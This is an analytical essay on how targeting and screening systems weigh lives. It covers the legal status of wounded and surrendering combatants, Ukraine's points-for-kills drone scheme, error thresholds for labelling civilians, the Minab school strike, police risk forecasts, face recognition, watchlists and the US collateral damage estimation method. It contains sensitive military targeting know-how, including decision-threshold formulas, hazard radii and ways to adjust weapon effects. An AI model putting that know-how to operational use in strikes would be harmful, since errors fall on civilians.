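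### Wounded fighters in the balance

Giving enemy combatants' lives zero weight follows the law of war, which lets an attacker kill combatants at any time during an armed conflict, even while they sleep, eat or bathe. *When you have to shoot, shoot!* (Rosenzweig, 2024) gives the example of the "Highway of Death" in February 1991, when US forces attacked an Iraqi column retreating from Kuwait and killed an estimated 400 soldiers. On the common reading of the law, the column was a legitimate target because the troops had not laid down their weapons and the war was still going on.

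The permission ends when a combatant is out of the fight. Under Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, this covers anyone who is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or cannot defend themselves because wounds or sickness have left them unconscious or otherwise incapacitated. The person must also refrain from hostile acts and not try to escape. A soldier with a wounded arm who keeps firing can therefore still be attacked.

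Nobody may target a person who is out of the fight, but lawyers disagree about whether incidental harm to that person counts in the proportionality test. Adams, a US officer, argues that it doesn't. He imagines a B-1 bomber attacking an Islamic State weapons store in Iraq. The first strike kills several fighters but leaves most of the building standing and one fighter lying outside, alive but unable to move. US policy treats him as a noncombatant, and the cutoff for expected noncombatant casualties is zero, so a second strike needs the Secretary of Defense's approval. The crew can't get it in time and flies home. The wounded man dies hours later, and other fighters carry off the weapons.

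The case is hypothetical, and it depends on the cutoff as much as on the man's status. With a cutoff of one, the strike would not have needed approval from Washington. Adams's legal argument is stronger. Article 51 prohibits excessive harm to civilians, and the Protocol's definition of civilians excludes members of the armed forces, wounded or not. He also relies on the 2008 Martić case, in which the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that fighters out of combat are not civilians. But that ruling concerned crimes against a "civilian population", so it bears only indirectly on the proportionality test.

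The opposing argument starts from the customary law duty to respect and protect the wounded. The ICRC puts harmless civilians and soldiers out of combat "on the same footing", although it accepts in its commentary that the Protocol forbids deliberately attacking those soldiers but not harming them incidentally in an attack on something else.

In December 2016 the Pentagon revised its law of war manual and took a middle position. Commanders generally need not count wounded combatants in the proportionality test, but they must take feasible precautions to reduce the risk to the wounded. A wounded fighter's life therefore counts when commanders choose how to attack, but generally not when they decide whether to attack. Software that took its limits from the 2015 glossary would count the same fighter equally with a civilian, so its designers have to know which document they are following.

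### Killing when capture is possible

The law has no such middle position for healthy combatants, and Rosenzweig shows the result with three pairs of targets. The targets in each pair have equal military value, and the attacker can strike only one of them.

In the first pair, the attacker can kill an F-35 pilot or destroy an F-35. The law gives no reason to prefer destroying the aircraft. In the second, the attacker can kill ten special forces soldiers or a hundred drone operators, and ten civilians will die either way. The law is again indifferent, although one choice kills ninety more people. The third pair has the same soldiers, but now twenty civilians would die with the special forces and ten with the drone operators. The attacker must choose the drone operators, which means 110 deaths instead of 30. In the sum form, that choice is the best one only if

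$$100w_e + 10w_c < 10w_e + 20w_c, \quad\text{so}\quad w_e < \frac{w_c}{9}$$

Anyone who values a combatant's life at more than a ninth of a civilian's would choose the other way.

Rosenzweig proposes that the law should in future be read as giving combatants' lives some weight. He does not present this as current law. Like Bohrer and Osiel, he separates a soldier's military value from the value of the soldier's life, but he also applies the distinction to enemy soldiers. He argues that technology now matters more than numbers in war, so armies should stop assuming that killing any given combatant is necessary. He cites the legal scholar Gabriella Blum, who holds that killing as many combatants as possible has become less important than disabling the dangerous ones.

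Others have argued that the law already restrains the killing of combatants. In its 2009 guidance, the ICRC said that attackers have no general duty to capture rather than kill, but may not use more force than is necessary in the circumstances. It linked this limit to control of territory and thought it would have little role in large battles between well-equipped armies. The American lawyer Ryan Goodman argued in 2013 that, in a narrow set of circumstances, the law forbids killing a combatant when it is plainly unnecessary. Michael Schmitt replied that no such duty exists. Rosenzweig reports the same criticism of the ICRC's guidance, that it reflects neither existing law nor what states believe the law to be. Geoffrey Corn, one of the scholars he cites, holds that commanders may choose to spare a combatant but never have to.

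How much weight a duty to capture would need depends on what "feasible" means. Suppose planners can kill an enemy officer from the air, or send a team that would certainly capture the officer but has a 5% chance of losing one soldier. If the military gain is the same, the raid is better only when

$$w_e > 0.05\,w_o$$

so the planners must value the officer's life at more than a twentieth of their own soldier's. If the duty applied only when capture added no risk at all, any weight above zero would be enough. That version should be the easiest for armies to accept, but on a conventional battlefield it would rarely apply, because taking prisoners usually requires soldiers to go and get them.

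If armies can regularly take prisoners with unmanned vehicles, the risk to their own soldiers becomes a weaker reason for killing enemy combatants. The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026) quotes President Volodymyr Zelensky saying that Ukrainian forces took a Russian position with only drones and ground robots, that the Russians there surrendered, and that Ukraine lost nobody. Zelensky gave no place or date, so the newspaper could not verify his account. *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026) reports an October statement by Kyiv that an operation using robots dropped behind enemy lines had led to the capture of more than 250 troops.

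### Enemy deaths as a measure of success

Some armies have counted enemy deaths as gains, rather than giving them zero weight. US commanders in Vietnam used the body count as a main measure of progress. They hoped to reach a "crossover point" at which the enemy lost soldiers faster than it could replace them. Units competed over the count and inflated it. In Operation Speedy Express, in 1968 and 1969, one division reported 10,899 enemy dead but captured only 748 weapons, which suggests that many of the dead were civilians.

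Ukraine has a similar aim. In January 2026 Zelensky said the "optimal level" of Russian losses was about 50,000 a month, enough to exceed the reinforcements Russia could send. *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (Rushton, 2026) reports that by late October the defence ministry had counted 302,000 casualties from drones alone that year. Analysts who spoke to the Washington Post thought Russia was probably losing more soldiers than it recruited, but one of them, Franz-Stefan Gady, said Russia would not run out of manpower. Another, Michael Kofman, said killing infantry would not be enough to win.

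The Ukrainian government's Army of Drones Bonus scheme, which began in 2024, gives units points for each Russian soldier they kill or wound and each piece of equipment they hit. Units submit at least two videos of each result, and experts in Kyiv review them. This makes it harder to fabricate kills than it was in the Vietnam War, but it does not show whether deaths are the right thing to count.

Units spend the points in an online store, Brave1 Market, on drones, ground robots, electronic warfare equipment and other gear. *What do front-line units pick most* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that orders total over $2 billion and that items in stock arrive in about eight days. Not all of these orders are paid for with points, since units can also use Ukrainian currency (Petrov, *Brave1 details evolving "ePoints" systems for decentralised procurement*).

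The government classifies the full list of values, but officials and reporters have disclosed many of them. The table uses the figures that Cleave (2026) reported in January. In May the Washington Post still reported 12 points for an infantryman. The dollar column is an estimate based on Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові результати* (2026), in which the commander of Ukraine's National Guard equates 1.7 million points with $195 million, or about $115 a point.

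| Result | Points | Approximate value in equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier wounded | 8 | $920 |
| Soldier killed | 12 | $1,380 |
| Drone operator killed | 25 | $2,875 |
| Tank destroyed | 40 | $4,600 |
| Soldier captured by drone | 120 | $13,800 |

### How the values changed

Killing a soldier earned two points when the scheme began and six from October 2024, according to Firstpost's *How Ukraine rewards troops engaged in war* (2025), which summarises a New York Times report. Firstpost says the reward rose to 12 points in May 2025, but the government's own account, Digital State UA's *Drone Bonus Program*, dates the rise to September. Destroying a tank earned 40 points both before and after that rise, so a tank went from being worth nearly seven dead soldiers to just over three.

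Officials made the change because Russia had pulled its vehicles back from the front and was sending small groups of infantry forward instead. The number therefore measures how useful a soldier's death is to Ukraine at that point in the war. Bohrer, Osiel and Rosenzweig call this kind of value military. The scheme does not count the other kind, the soldier's worth as a person.

The government has kept adjusting the values. In March 2026 it added a multiplier for new ways of using unmanned systems, and the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Updated e-Points system* extended the scheme to snipers, mobile air-defence crews and army aviation. In April the ministry announced that killing a drone operator would earn twice as much as killing an infantryman, close to the ratio Cleave had already reported. The latest change came on 4 December, when the ministry set the reward for shooting down a jet-powered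 attack drone at five times that for an ordinary one (Laichter, 2026, *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*). Units can also earn points without hurting anyone, by evacuating people or by sending a robot on a supply run instead of soldiers.

Mykhailo Fedorov, who helped design the scheme and is now defence minister, believes the point values change what units do. In Euromaidan Press's summary of a Politico report, he says raising the reward for killing infantry from two points to six doubled the number killed in a month. He has also described a "self-reinforcing cycle", in which units that kill more infantry get more drones and use them to kill more.

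His figures can't isolate the effect of the points, because Russia was also exposing more infantry, Ukraine was getting more drones, and Russian losses tend to rise in autumn and winter, when soldiers have less cover. A drone commander with the call sign Stun told the New York Times that his unit goes where it is needed and does not chase points. Even if every crew does the same, the scheme affects who dies, because it sends more drones to the units that kill most.

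### What the points imply about capture

A capture earns ten times as much as a kill. For a crew that cared only about points, and for which either attempt took the same time and equipment, trying to capture a soldier would be the better choice whenever

$$120\,q > 12\,k$$

where q is the chance that the capture succeeds and k the chance that an attack kills. If an attack has a 60% chance of killing, a capture needs only a 6% chance of success.

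But a capture usually takes longer than a kill. 24 Kanal's *Підлетіли до позицій і наказали скласти зброю* (2026) describes a two-day operation near Pokrovsk in July 2026, in which a Ukrainian regiment used a drone with a loudspeaker to persuade three Russian soldiers to surrender and follow the drone to Ukrainian lines. At the reported values, three prisoners earn 360 points, as much as thirty dead infantrymen. A crew that expected to kill fewer than thirty infantrymen in those two days would have earned more points by taking the prisoners.

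The government pays infantry on a similar principle. Under a cabinet resolution of June 2026, soldiers receive 100,000 hryvnias (about $2,200) for a prisoner and 15,000 for a filmed kill in a firefight or hand-to-hand combat, as RBC-Ukraine's *Військовим доплачуватимуть за знищених і полонених росіян* (2026) reports. The ratio is lower, at just under seven to one, and the money goes to the soldiers rather than towards their unit's equipment.

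Ukraine offers these premiums because it needs more prisoners to exchange for its own, as Fedorov explained in TSN's *100 тисяч за полоненого та 15 тисяч за ліквідацію* (2026). Much of the 120 points therefore reflects the value placed on Ukrainian soldiers in Russian captivity rather than on enemy lives. If the exchanges stopped, the reason for the premium would largely disappear, and the points would still reward killing.

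They also do little to protect a soldier who tries to surrender where nobody can collect him, because q is then close to zero. The crew earns nothing by leaving him alone and, if the reviewers accept the video, 12 points by killing him. The reviewers can refuse, but the reported values include no deduction for killing someone who had surrendered, so at worst the crew scores zero. Similarly, a unit earns 8 points for a wounded soldier and 12 for a dead one. If it can upgrade a wounding to a kill, it gains four points from a second strike on a soldier who can no longer fight. The law forbids that strike, and the published accounts do not explain how reviewers treat it.

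Russia has also been paying its units 25,000 rubles for each filmed hit on personnel since February 2026, according to 112.ua's *Russia Offers Cash Bounties for Attacks on Ukrainian Forces*, which relies on another Ukrainian outlet.

### Recognising surrender and injury

A video from April 2026, one of those Ukrainian units submitted for points, shows how hard it can be to tell whether someone is surrendering. An attack drone dives at a Russian soldier in a field. He notices it only when it is almost on him, throws his hands above his head and begins to run. The video cuts out, and a second drone films his body. The Washington Post, which could not verify the footage, does not call this a surrender. Raised hands are a common sign of surrender, but his running may have been panic, or it may have been an attempt to escape, which would end the protection that surrender gives.

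A person was flying that drone. An autonomous weapon would have to make the same judgment from its sensors, just as quickly, and be able to break off the attack. It would need to recognise raised hands, a white flag or a dropped rifle, and to detect if the person then reached for a weapon. It would also have to keep checking for these signs after selecting a target, because a soldier may surrender only after seeing the weapon approach.

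Injury is harder to recognise because it may produce no signal. A soldier lying still may be asleep, hiding, dead or unconscious from wounds. The law permits attacking a sleeping soldier but not one unconscious from wounds, and the two can look the same in a thermal image taken from above. Better image recognition will not help if the image doesn't show the difference. The weapon would need either other information, such as whether an explosion had just hit that spot, or a rule against attacking people who are not moving, which would also spare some lawful targets.

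Designers must also decide how sure the software has to be. Let p be the probability that the person is out of the fight, g the gain from hitting a combatant who is not, and h the penalty for hitting one who is. A system that maximises its expected score attacks when

$$(1-p)\,g > p\,h, \quad\text{or}\quad p < \frac{g}{g+h}$$

If the system gets 12 points for a kill and no penalty for attacking someone who is out of the fight, it attacks unless it is certain that the person is out of the fight. To make it hold fire whenever the chance of that is above 1%, designers would have to set the penalty at 99 times the gain, or 1,188 points. They could instead set the 1% limit directly. Either way, the system relies on its own estimate of that chance, which may be wrong in smoke, at night or with people unlike those in its training data.

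The operations of 2026 show that a machine can receive a surrender when people handle the communication. The regiment near Pokrovsk had two days, a loudspeaker, a pilot who could respond to what the soldiers did, and a route to Ukrainian lines. An attack drone that explodes on impact has none of these unless its designers or crew provide them. If the drone can't give instructions or lead someone to safety, software that recognises a surrender can only steer it away or towards another target.

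## Deciding who is a civilian: labels, errors and their costs

Any protection an objective gives civilians depends on an earlier judgment that they are civilians. If software labels a shepherd as a fighter, his death is not included in the civilian count, so no weight or limit on that count can protect him. Planners then also have no reason to look for a smaller bomb.

The opposite mistake is to label a fighter as a civilian, who may then go on to kill soldiers or civilians. With the same software and information, making one error rarer makes the other more common, so whoever sets the threshold for the label decides how to divide the risk.

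### What a threshold implies

Let p be the probability that a person is a threat, B the benefit of acting against a real threat, and C the cost of acting against someone who is not one. (C is a cost here, no longer a number of deaths.) The action might be a strike, an arrest or a search. If doing nothing has a value of zero, acting is the better choice when

$$pB > (1-p)\,C, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

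This is the rule for surrendering soldiers from the previous section, restated in terms of the chance that the person is a threat. It also works backwards. If designers act above a threshold t, the costs that would make t the best threshold satisfy

$$\frac{C}{B} = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

Striking only when a target is at least 90% likely to be hostile implies that a wrong strike does nine times as much harm as a right one does good. A threshold of 50% implies that the harm and the good are equal, and one of 10% that the harm is only a ninth of the good. US intelligence analysts may call something "likely" once they give it a 55% chance. A commander who strikes whenever analysts call a target "likely" to be hostile is therefore treating the harm of a wrong strike as about 1.2 times the good of a right one.

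The weight on the user's own soldiers is part of B, the benefit of shooting an attacker. Suppose a car approaches a checkpoint, and shooting the driver would save three soldiers if the driver is a suicide bomber. If soldiers and civilians count equally, B is three lives and C, the harm of shooting a civilian, is one, so the guards should shoot once p, the probability that the driver is a bomber, passes 25%. If one soldier counts as three civilians, the threshold falls to 10%. A high weight on soldiers therefore leads planners to accept more foreseen civilian deaths and guards to shoot more civilians whom they mistake for attackers.

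The p in the rule can be far below the accuracy that a developer advertises. In a town of 10,000 people, 100 of them fighters, software that flags 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else would flag 90 fighters and 990 civilians. A flagged person would have about an 8% chance of being a fighter. Striking everyone flagged would be better than striking nobody only if the harm from a wrong strike were less than an eleventh of the benefit from a right one.

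Commanders can often look again before they decide. If another check costs k and settles the question, it is better than striking at once whenever

$$k < (1-p)\,C$$

If C is nine times B and p is 95%, p is already above the threshold, but the check is worth making even if it uses up 44% of the benefit.

### Where labels come from

An object detector is software that learns from labelled images to mark vehicles, weapons or people in new ones. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Project Maven's algorithms correctly identified objects such as tanks about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in snow, while soldiers were right 84% of the time. Newer detectors probably do better. But even a perfect rifle detector would not show whether the person holding the rifle belongs to an armed force, because guards, police officers and farmers carry rifles too. The score a detector gives each object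 also isn't necessarily the probability that the label is correct. Unless developers have checked the scores against outcomes, labels that score 0.9 may be correct much less than 90% of the time.

Other labels come from behaviour, such as whom a person meets, where they drive or what they carry. Israel's Lavender system scored people in Gaza on such signs of militancy. Human analysts make the same kind of inference. In August 2021 a US drone crew in Kabul followed an aid worker's car for hours and took his stops and the containers he loaded as signs of an attack. The resulting strike killed ten civilians, including seven children. Investigators blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes. Software that adds up suspicious acts can make the same error if it doesn't account for innocent explanations.

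Age and sex are the crudest signs that someone is a fighter. Suppose the town has 2,500 men of fighting age and all 100 fighters are among them. Knowing that someone is in this group raises the probability that he is a fighter from 1% to 4%. An army that treated every man in the group as a fighter would be weighting the harm of striking a civilian at no more than a twenty-fourth of the benefit of striking a fighter. The sign looks more useful when combined with the software's flag, because a flagged man in this group has a 27% chance of being a fighter. The list then holds 90 fighters and 240 civilians, all of them men of fighting age.

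The proxy can also enter through the training data. Jo Becker and Scott Shane reported in the New York Times in 2012 that the Obama administration counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. Software trained on such records would learn to label men near a strike as fighters, and tests against the same records would score those labels as correct.

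Site databases label places and, in effect, the people inside them. The US military keeps lists of targets and also no-strike lists, which record protected places such as hospitals and schools. A no-strike list protects a place only if someone has added it. An entry on a target list can become wrong when a site's use changes and nobody updates the entry. If 2% of military sites change use each year, an entry that nobody has checked for six years has an 89% chance of still being right. That is below a 90% threshold, and a strike on a building may call for a much higher one, because a single mistake can kill everyone inside. If destroying the target is worth five lives and a mistake would kill 150 people, the threshold is 150/155, or about 97%, and the unchecked entry falls below it within two years.

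### The presumption of civilian status

Additional Protocol I addresses doubt about people in Article 50 and about places in Article 52(3). Under the second rule, attackers who are in doubt must presume that the enemy is not using a house, a place of worship or a school for military action.

The 2016 US Law of War Manual denied that customary law contained a presumption of civilian status. The Pentagon reversed this position on 31 July 2023. Under the revised manual, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department’s Law of War*, doubts that this changes how much evidence an attack requires. Commanders already needed some evidence before 2023, and the US Army already applied the presumption in practice. Presuming civilian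 status may still make commanders take doubt more seriously.

The presumption doesn't set a threshold. The manual requires a belief that is honest and, on Voss's reading, also reasonable, and it lists circumstances that affect how much certainty a commander needs. These circumstances correspond closely to the terms of the formula. The risk to civilians from a mistaken decision is C. The military advantage and the risk to friendly forces belong to B, and the time and resources available determine how burdensome another check would be. Voss says officers can't put numbers on these factors in practice and rely on intuition and experience. Developers whose software sorts people automatically have to choose a number, even if only by accepting a default setting.

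A person can also lose civilian protection through a broad reading of the rules, even when the facts are not in dispute. The Pentagon's 2023 revision of its Law of War Manual kept broad language on direct participation in hostilities. Senator Dick Durbin and Representative Sara Jacobs warned that this language might cover people whose work sustains a war economically, such as workers at an oil refinery whose revenue pays for the fighting. If a developer built that reading into software, the system would label the refinery's workers as targets even if it made no factual errors.

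The revision did add examples of feasible precautions. One is to review previously approved targets at reasonable intervals, and again when circumstances change.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli air campaign against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during the school week. A UN fact-finding mission identified the weapon as a US Tomahawk. According to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), the mission found that the first strike hit the lower floor and the second the upper floor, where children had moved.

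Reported death tolls differ. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives the local prosecutor's count of 156 and an independent count of 157, including 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168 dead. According to *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press report in Gulf News, there has been no final accounting.

The school building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images showing that a wall separated the school from the compound by 2016. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026) reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies the US military with information on foreign forces, still had the school labelled as a military target.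 Sources briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command had built its targeting coordinates from the agency's outdated data. The New York Times (2026) reported that Iran's navy had not been a high priority for the agency.

An intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Others missed the analyst's note, and the systems that held the information were not connected. These accounts come mostly from unnamed officials, but they agree that the label was out of date.

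AI's role is less clear. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets in the campaign and to help choose weapons. Maven worked with Claude, Anthropic's language model, which according to the New York Times helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. In March, officials thought it unlikely that an AI system had caused the error. By September the account had changed. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, relays a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an internal Pentagon review named four contributing causes: flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI.

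Overreliance is a weaker claim than Erfan's headline, because it describes how people used the software and doesn't establish that Maven or Claude selected the school. The wall also went up before Project Maven began in 2017, so the label was already out of date when the software arrived. Defense One (2026) argued that the strike showed Maven moving targets forward faster than humans could validate them. Speed may well have reduced the chance of catching the error, but the error had also gone uncorrected through about a decade of slower work. Software that compared each entry with recent images might have caught it.

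It may not be possible to separate human error cleanly from machine error either. US investigators reportedly called the mistake a "common – but sometimes devastating – human error in wartime". Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* objects that targeting software shapes how people process intelligence, and argues that the duty to verify targets extends to the accuracy of the software. On that view, an officer who approves a target because Maven displays it has not verified the target unless someone has checked the underlying data.

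In conclusions published on 17 September, the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, so the deaths were not incidental harm from a strike on the compound. According to Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), a Reuters report, the mission found that the United States had failed to update its databases or confirm that the building was military. The mission considered this reckless rather than merely negligent, because US forces struck while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". In terms of the formula, it accused them of striking despite knowing that p was too low.

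"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, Rona (2026) thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. The evidence that US forces were aware of the risk matters most here, because an outdated entry may have left its users with no doubt. The White House and the State Department rejected the findings. President Trump had said in June that nobody attacked the school on purpose.

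A violation of the law doesn't require such awareness. Amnesty International concluded in *USA/Iran* (2026) that US forces had failed to take feasible precautions, which is a serious breach even if everyone involved believed the target was military. Lawfare pointed out that calling the strike a mistake does not remove responsibility, and that failing to maintain no-strike lists could itself violate the law. In November, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) examined the evidence of a violation in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*. They took up US accountability separately in *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*.

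The Pentagon's own findings would help settle what its officers knew. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the department intended to withhold them until after the November elections.

### Police forecasts with a stated price

Richard Berk, a statistician and criminologist at the University of Pennsylvania, builds software that forecasts crime. Before he trains it, he asks officials how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one missed offender, a question armies usually leave unanswered. The training then penalises a missed offender that many times as heavily as a false alarm.

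In *Forecasting Domestic Violence* (2016), Berk, Susan Sorenson and Geoffrey Barnes used more than 28,000 cases from a large US metropolitan area in which a defendant faced domestic violence charges. The software forecast whether each defendant would be arrested for domestic violence again within two years, so that a magistrate could decide whom to release before trial. The researchers treated a missed offender as about ten times as costly as a false alarm. With B at ten and C at one, the threshold is

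$$\frac{1}{10+1} \approx 9\%$$

A defendant with a 10% chance of another arrest would therefore count as a bad risk. At the threshold, magistrates who followed the forecasts would detain ten people who would not have been arrested again for each one who would. Those ten would lose their liberty and perhaps their jobs because of false alarms, while misses would harm partners and family members.

About 20% of the defendants whom magistrates released were rearrested for domestic violence within two years. The researchers estimated that the figure could fall to 10% if magistrates released only those whom the software forecast to be safe. Whether that reduction justifies the extra detentions depends on the ratio, which officials can at least debate because it is written down. The software's labels also record arrests rather than offences, so if police arrest one group more readily than another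 for the same conduct, the software will overstate the first group's risk.

Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Police may still use software to support a human assessment based on facts linked to a crime. The Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

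### Faces at the border

Face recognition software compares two images and reports a match if their similarity exceeds a threshold. Who suffers from an error depends on the task. At a passport gate, the software compares a traveller with the photo in their own passport, so a missed match delays an honest traveller and a false match lets an impostor through. When officers check a traveller's face against a watchlist, a false match gets an innocent person stopped, and a missed match lets a wanted person go.

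Suppose a million travellers pass a watchlist camera, ten of them are wanted, and the software finds all ten but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It will flag about 1,000 innocent people, and only about 1% of its alerts will be right. Most alerts were also wrong at the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, where South Wales Police recorded 2,297 false alerts out of 2,470. Better software and stricter thresholds have since reduced false alerts. In the year to September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces and counted ten false alerts.

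Eight of those ten people were Black. Ten cases are too few to measure a bias, and the figure depends partly on where police placed the cameras, but larger tests have found similar disparities. Researchers at NIST, the US standards agency, reported in 2019 that many algorithms produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for some demographic groups as for others. In the US images, the rates were higher for Asian and African American faces than for white faces. A single threshold can therefore expose some travellers to far more wrongful stops than others, even though C is nominally the same for everyone.

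Border agencies are expanding these systems. Since December 2025, a US rule has allowed officers to photograph all foreign nationals entering or leaving the country. In October 2025, the EU began registering the faces and fingerprints of short-stay visitors from outside the bloc.

### Terrorism watchlists

A correct face match harms a person who should not have been on the watchlist. The US government adds people to its terrorism watchlist on "reasonable suspicion", a standard well below the proof needed for a conviction. CBS News reported in 2023 that the list held about two million people, up from about 1.2 million in 2017. People on it can face extra searches and questioning, and the smaller No Fly List bars people from flights.

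Officials have personal reasons to prefer false alarms. In December 2009 a man who was not on the No Fly List tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit, although his father had warned a US embassy about him. The government afterwards lowered the standard for adding people to the list. An official who leaves a future attacker off the list may face a public inquiry, while someone wrongly listed may never learn who listed them or why. The official's risk of blame is therefore counted in B, while the innocent person's losses are barely counted in C.

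Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, spent years trying to correct such an error. In 2004 an FBI agent put her on the No Fly List by ticking the wrong boxes on a form. Police handcuffed and detained her at San Francisco airport in January 2005. The agent acknowledged the mistake only in 2013, after she sued, and a judge ordered the government to correct its records in 2014.

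Challenges to a No Fly List placement remain slow, although the government can no longer end one simply by taking the person off the list. It removed Yonas Fikre, a US citizen, in 2016 and declared that it would not put him back based on the information it then had. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this did not end his lawsuit, because the government had not shown that it would not list him again for the same conduct.

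## How civilian deaths are estimated before a strike

Once planners have decided which people and places near a target are civilian, they predict how many of those people a strike would hurt. Planning software that limits or penalises civilian deaths needs the same prediction to estimate C, the expected civilian toll. The US military's method is well documented because the Pentagon has released the 2015 instruction in which the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe it.

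Newer versions exist, but little about them is public. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) cites a version E, dated 31 July 2024, and the lettering implies that two others came between. The syllabus lists the same five levels of analysis as the 2015 instruction but doesn't give the formula, so details may have changed. The course takes five days, and students must score at least 80% on both a practical and a written exam. Schools in Canada, France, Australia and the Netherlands and a NATO centre in Britain also teach the course, so these allies probably use similar calculations for their estimates.

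### Five questions and five levels

The 2015 instruction requires answers to five questions before a strike:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected sites, or toxic or environmental hazards within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon or method reduce the damage and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian and noncombatant casualties is the attack likely to cause?
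5. Would the harm be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and does a higher commander need to decide?

Planners therefore look for a less harmful way to attack before they count casualties, which fits the duty to take precautions. But the later answers depend on the first, and according to a footnote in the instruction, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. An estimate cannot correct that error, because it leaves out the people inside a building that planners have wrongly labelled as purely military.

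To answer the second and third questions, analysts work through up to four levels. At each level they draw a hazard area around the target and check it for protected people and places. If the area is clear, the result is "low" and the strike can go ahead under that level's restrictions. If it isn't, they move up a level, where tighter restrictions on the weapon usually shrink the area. Analysts predict a number of casualties only at level 5.

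| Level | Weapon the analysts assume | Risk accepted at the edge of the hazard area |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory | Under 10% chance of a serious wound to someone standing in the open |
| 2 | Any guided weapon of a general type | Same as level 1 |
| 3 | A specific warhead, sometimes with a delayed fuze | Same as level 1 |
| 4 | A specific warhead, usually exploding underground or inside the target | Under 1% structural damage from blast |
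| 5 | The weapon chosen at level 3 or 4 | No threshold, because analysts estimate casualties instead |

People can still be at risk when the result is "low". If fifty people stand just outside the hazard area and each has a 2% chance of a serious wound, one serious wound is expected on average, but the result is still low. The 10% threshold is for a person wearing a light military uniform, and the instruction sets no separate threshold for children.

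Level 4 relies on the assumption that civilians are indoors, where collapsing walls are the main danger. The instruction states that the effects of debris thrown by the blast "have not been characterized", although operations have shown that it is a significant hazard. The instruction also defines the level 4 threshold inconsistently, as less than 1% damage and as less than a 1% probability of damage.

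Analysts can stop at the first low result. When they do, the method, like a hard limit, gives them no reason to choose a small bomb over a larger one that also produces a low result.

### Effect radii and mitigation

The size of the hazard area comes from tables that a joint weapons-effects group publishes for each US munition. Each radius combines the distance at which the warhead is dangerous with an allowance for error. That allowance is

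$$\text{total error} = \sqrt{(\text{delivery error})^2 + (\text{location error})^2}$$

where the delivery error is the distance from the aimpoint within which 90% of weapons land, and the location error is the distance from the recorded coordinates within which the target really lies 90% of the time. If these are 6 and 8 metres, the total error is 10 metres. A warhead that is dangerous out to 150 metres would then have a radius of about 160 metres, if the two distances are simply added. The compilers round the figures up, which makes the estimate more cautious.

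Analysts can reduce the area a bomb affects, or its effects there, in five ways. They can set the fuze so that the bomb explodes underground or inside the target, where the ground or structure absorbs most of the fragments, though the crater may throw up debris. They can set it to explode in the air, which spares buildings but puts people outdoors in more danger from fragments. They can recommend a direction of attack, since most of the lethal effects travel forwards from the warhead. They can take account of walls, trees or other buildings that stand between the bomb and civilians. They can also move the aimpoint away from a protected site, as long as the strike would still have the intended effect on the target.

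These restrictions can put the attackers at greater risk. The instruction describes a balance between risk to the mission, risk to the attacking forces and risk of collateral damage. According to the instruction, the first two can rise as analysts move up the levels. For instance, a pilot who has to approach from one direction may have to fly past an air-defence battery. If threats make the recommended direction impractical, commanders may drop the recommendation, change the weapon, use other means or call off the attack, depending on their orders and the sensitivity of the target. The instruction doesn't specify how much risk the pilot should accept for each civilian spared.

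### The casualty formula

If protected people or places remain inside the hazard area after all this, analysts move to level 5. For each building or open space affected, they calculate

$$\text{casualty estimate} = \frac{\text{affected square feet}}{1000} \times \text{population density} \times \text{casualty factor}$$

The affected area is the total floor area multiplied by the share that lies inside the weapon's radius, rounded to the nearest 5%. Population density is the number of people per 1,000 square feet. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, produces tables that list densities by building type, with separate values for day, night and special events such as religious holidays. Commanders can substitute better local intelligence if they have it.

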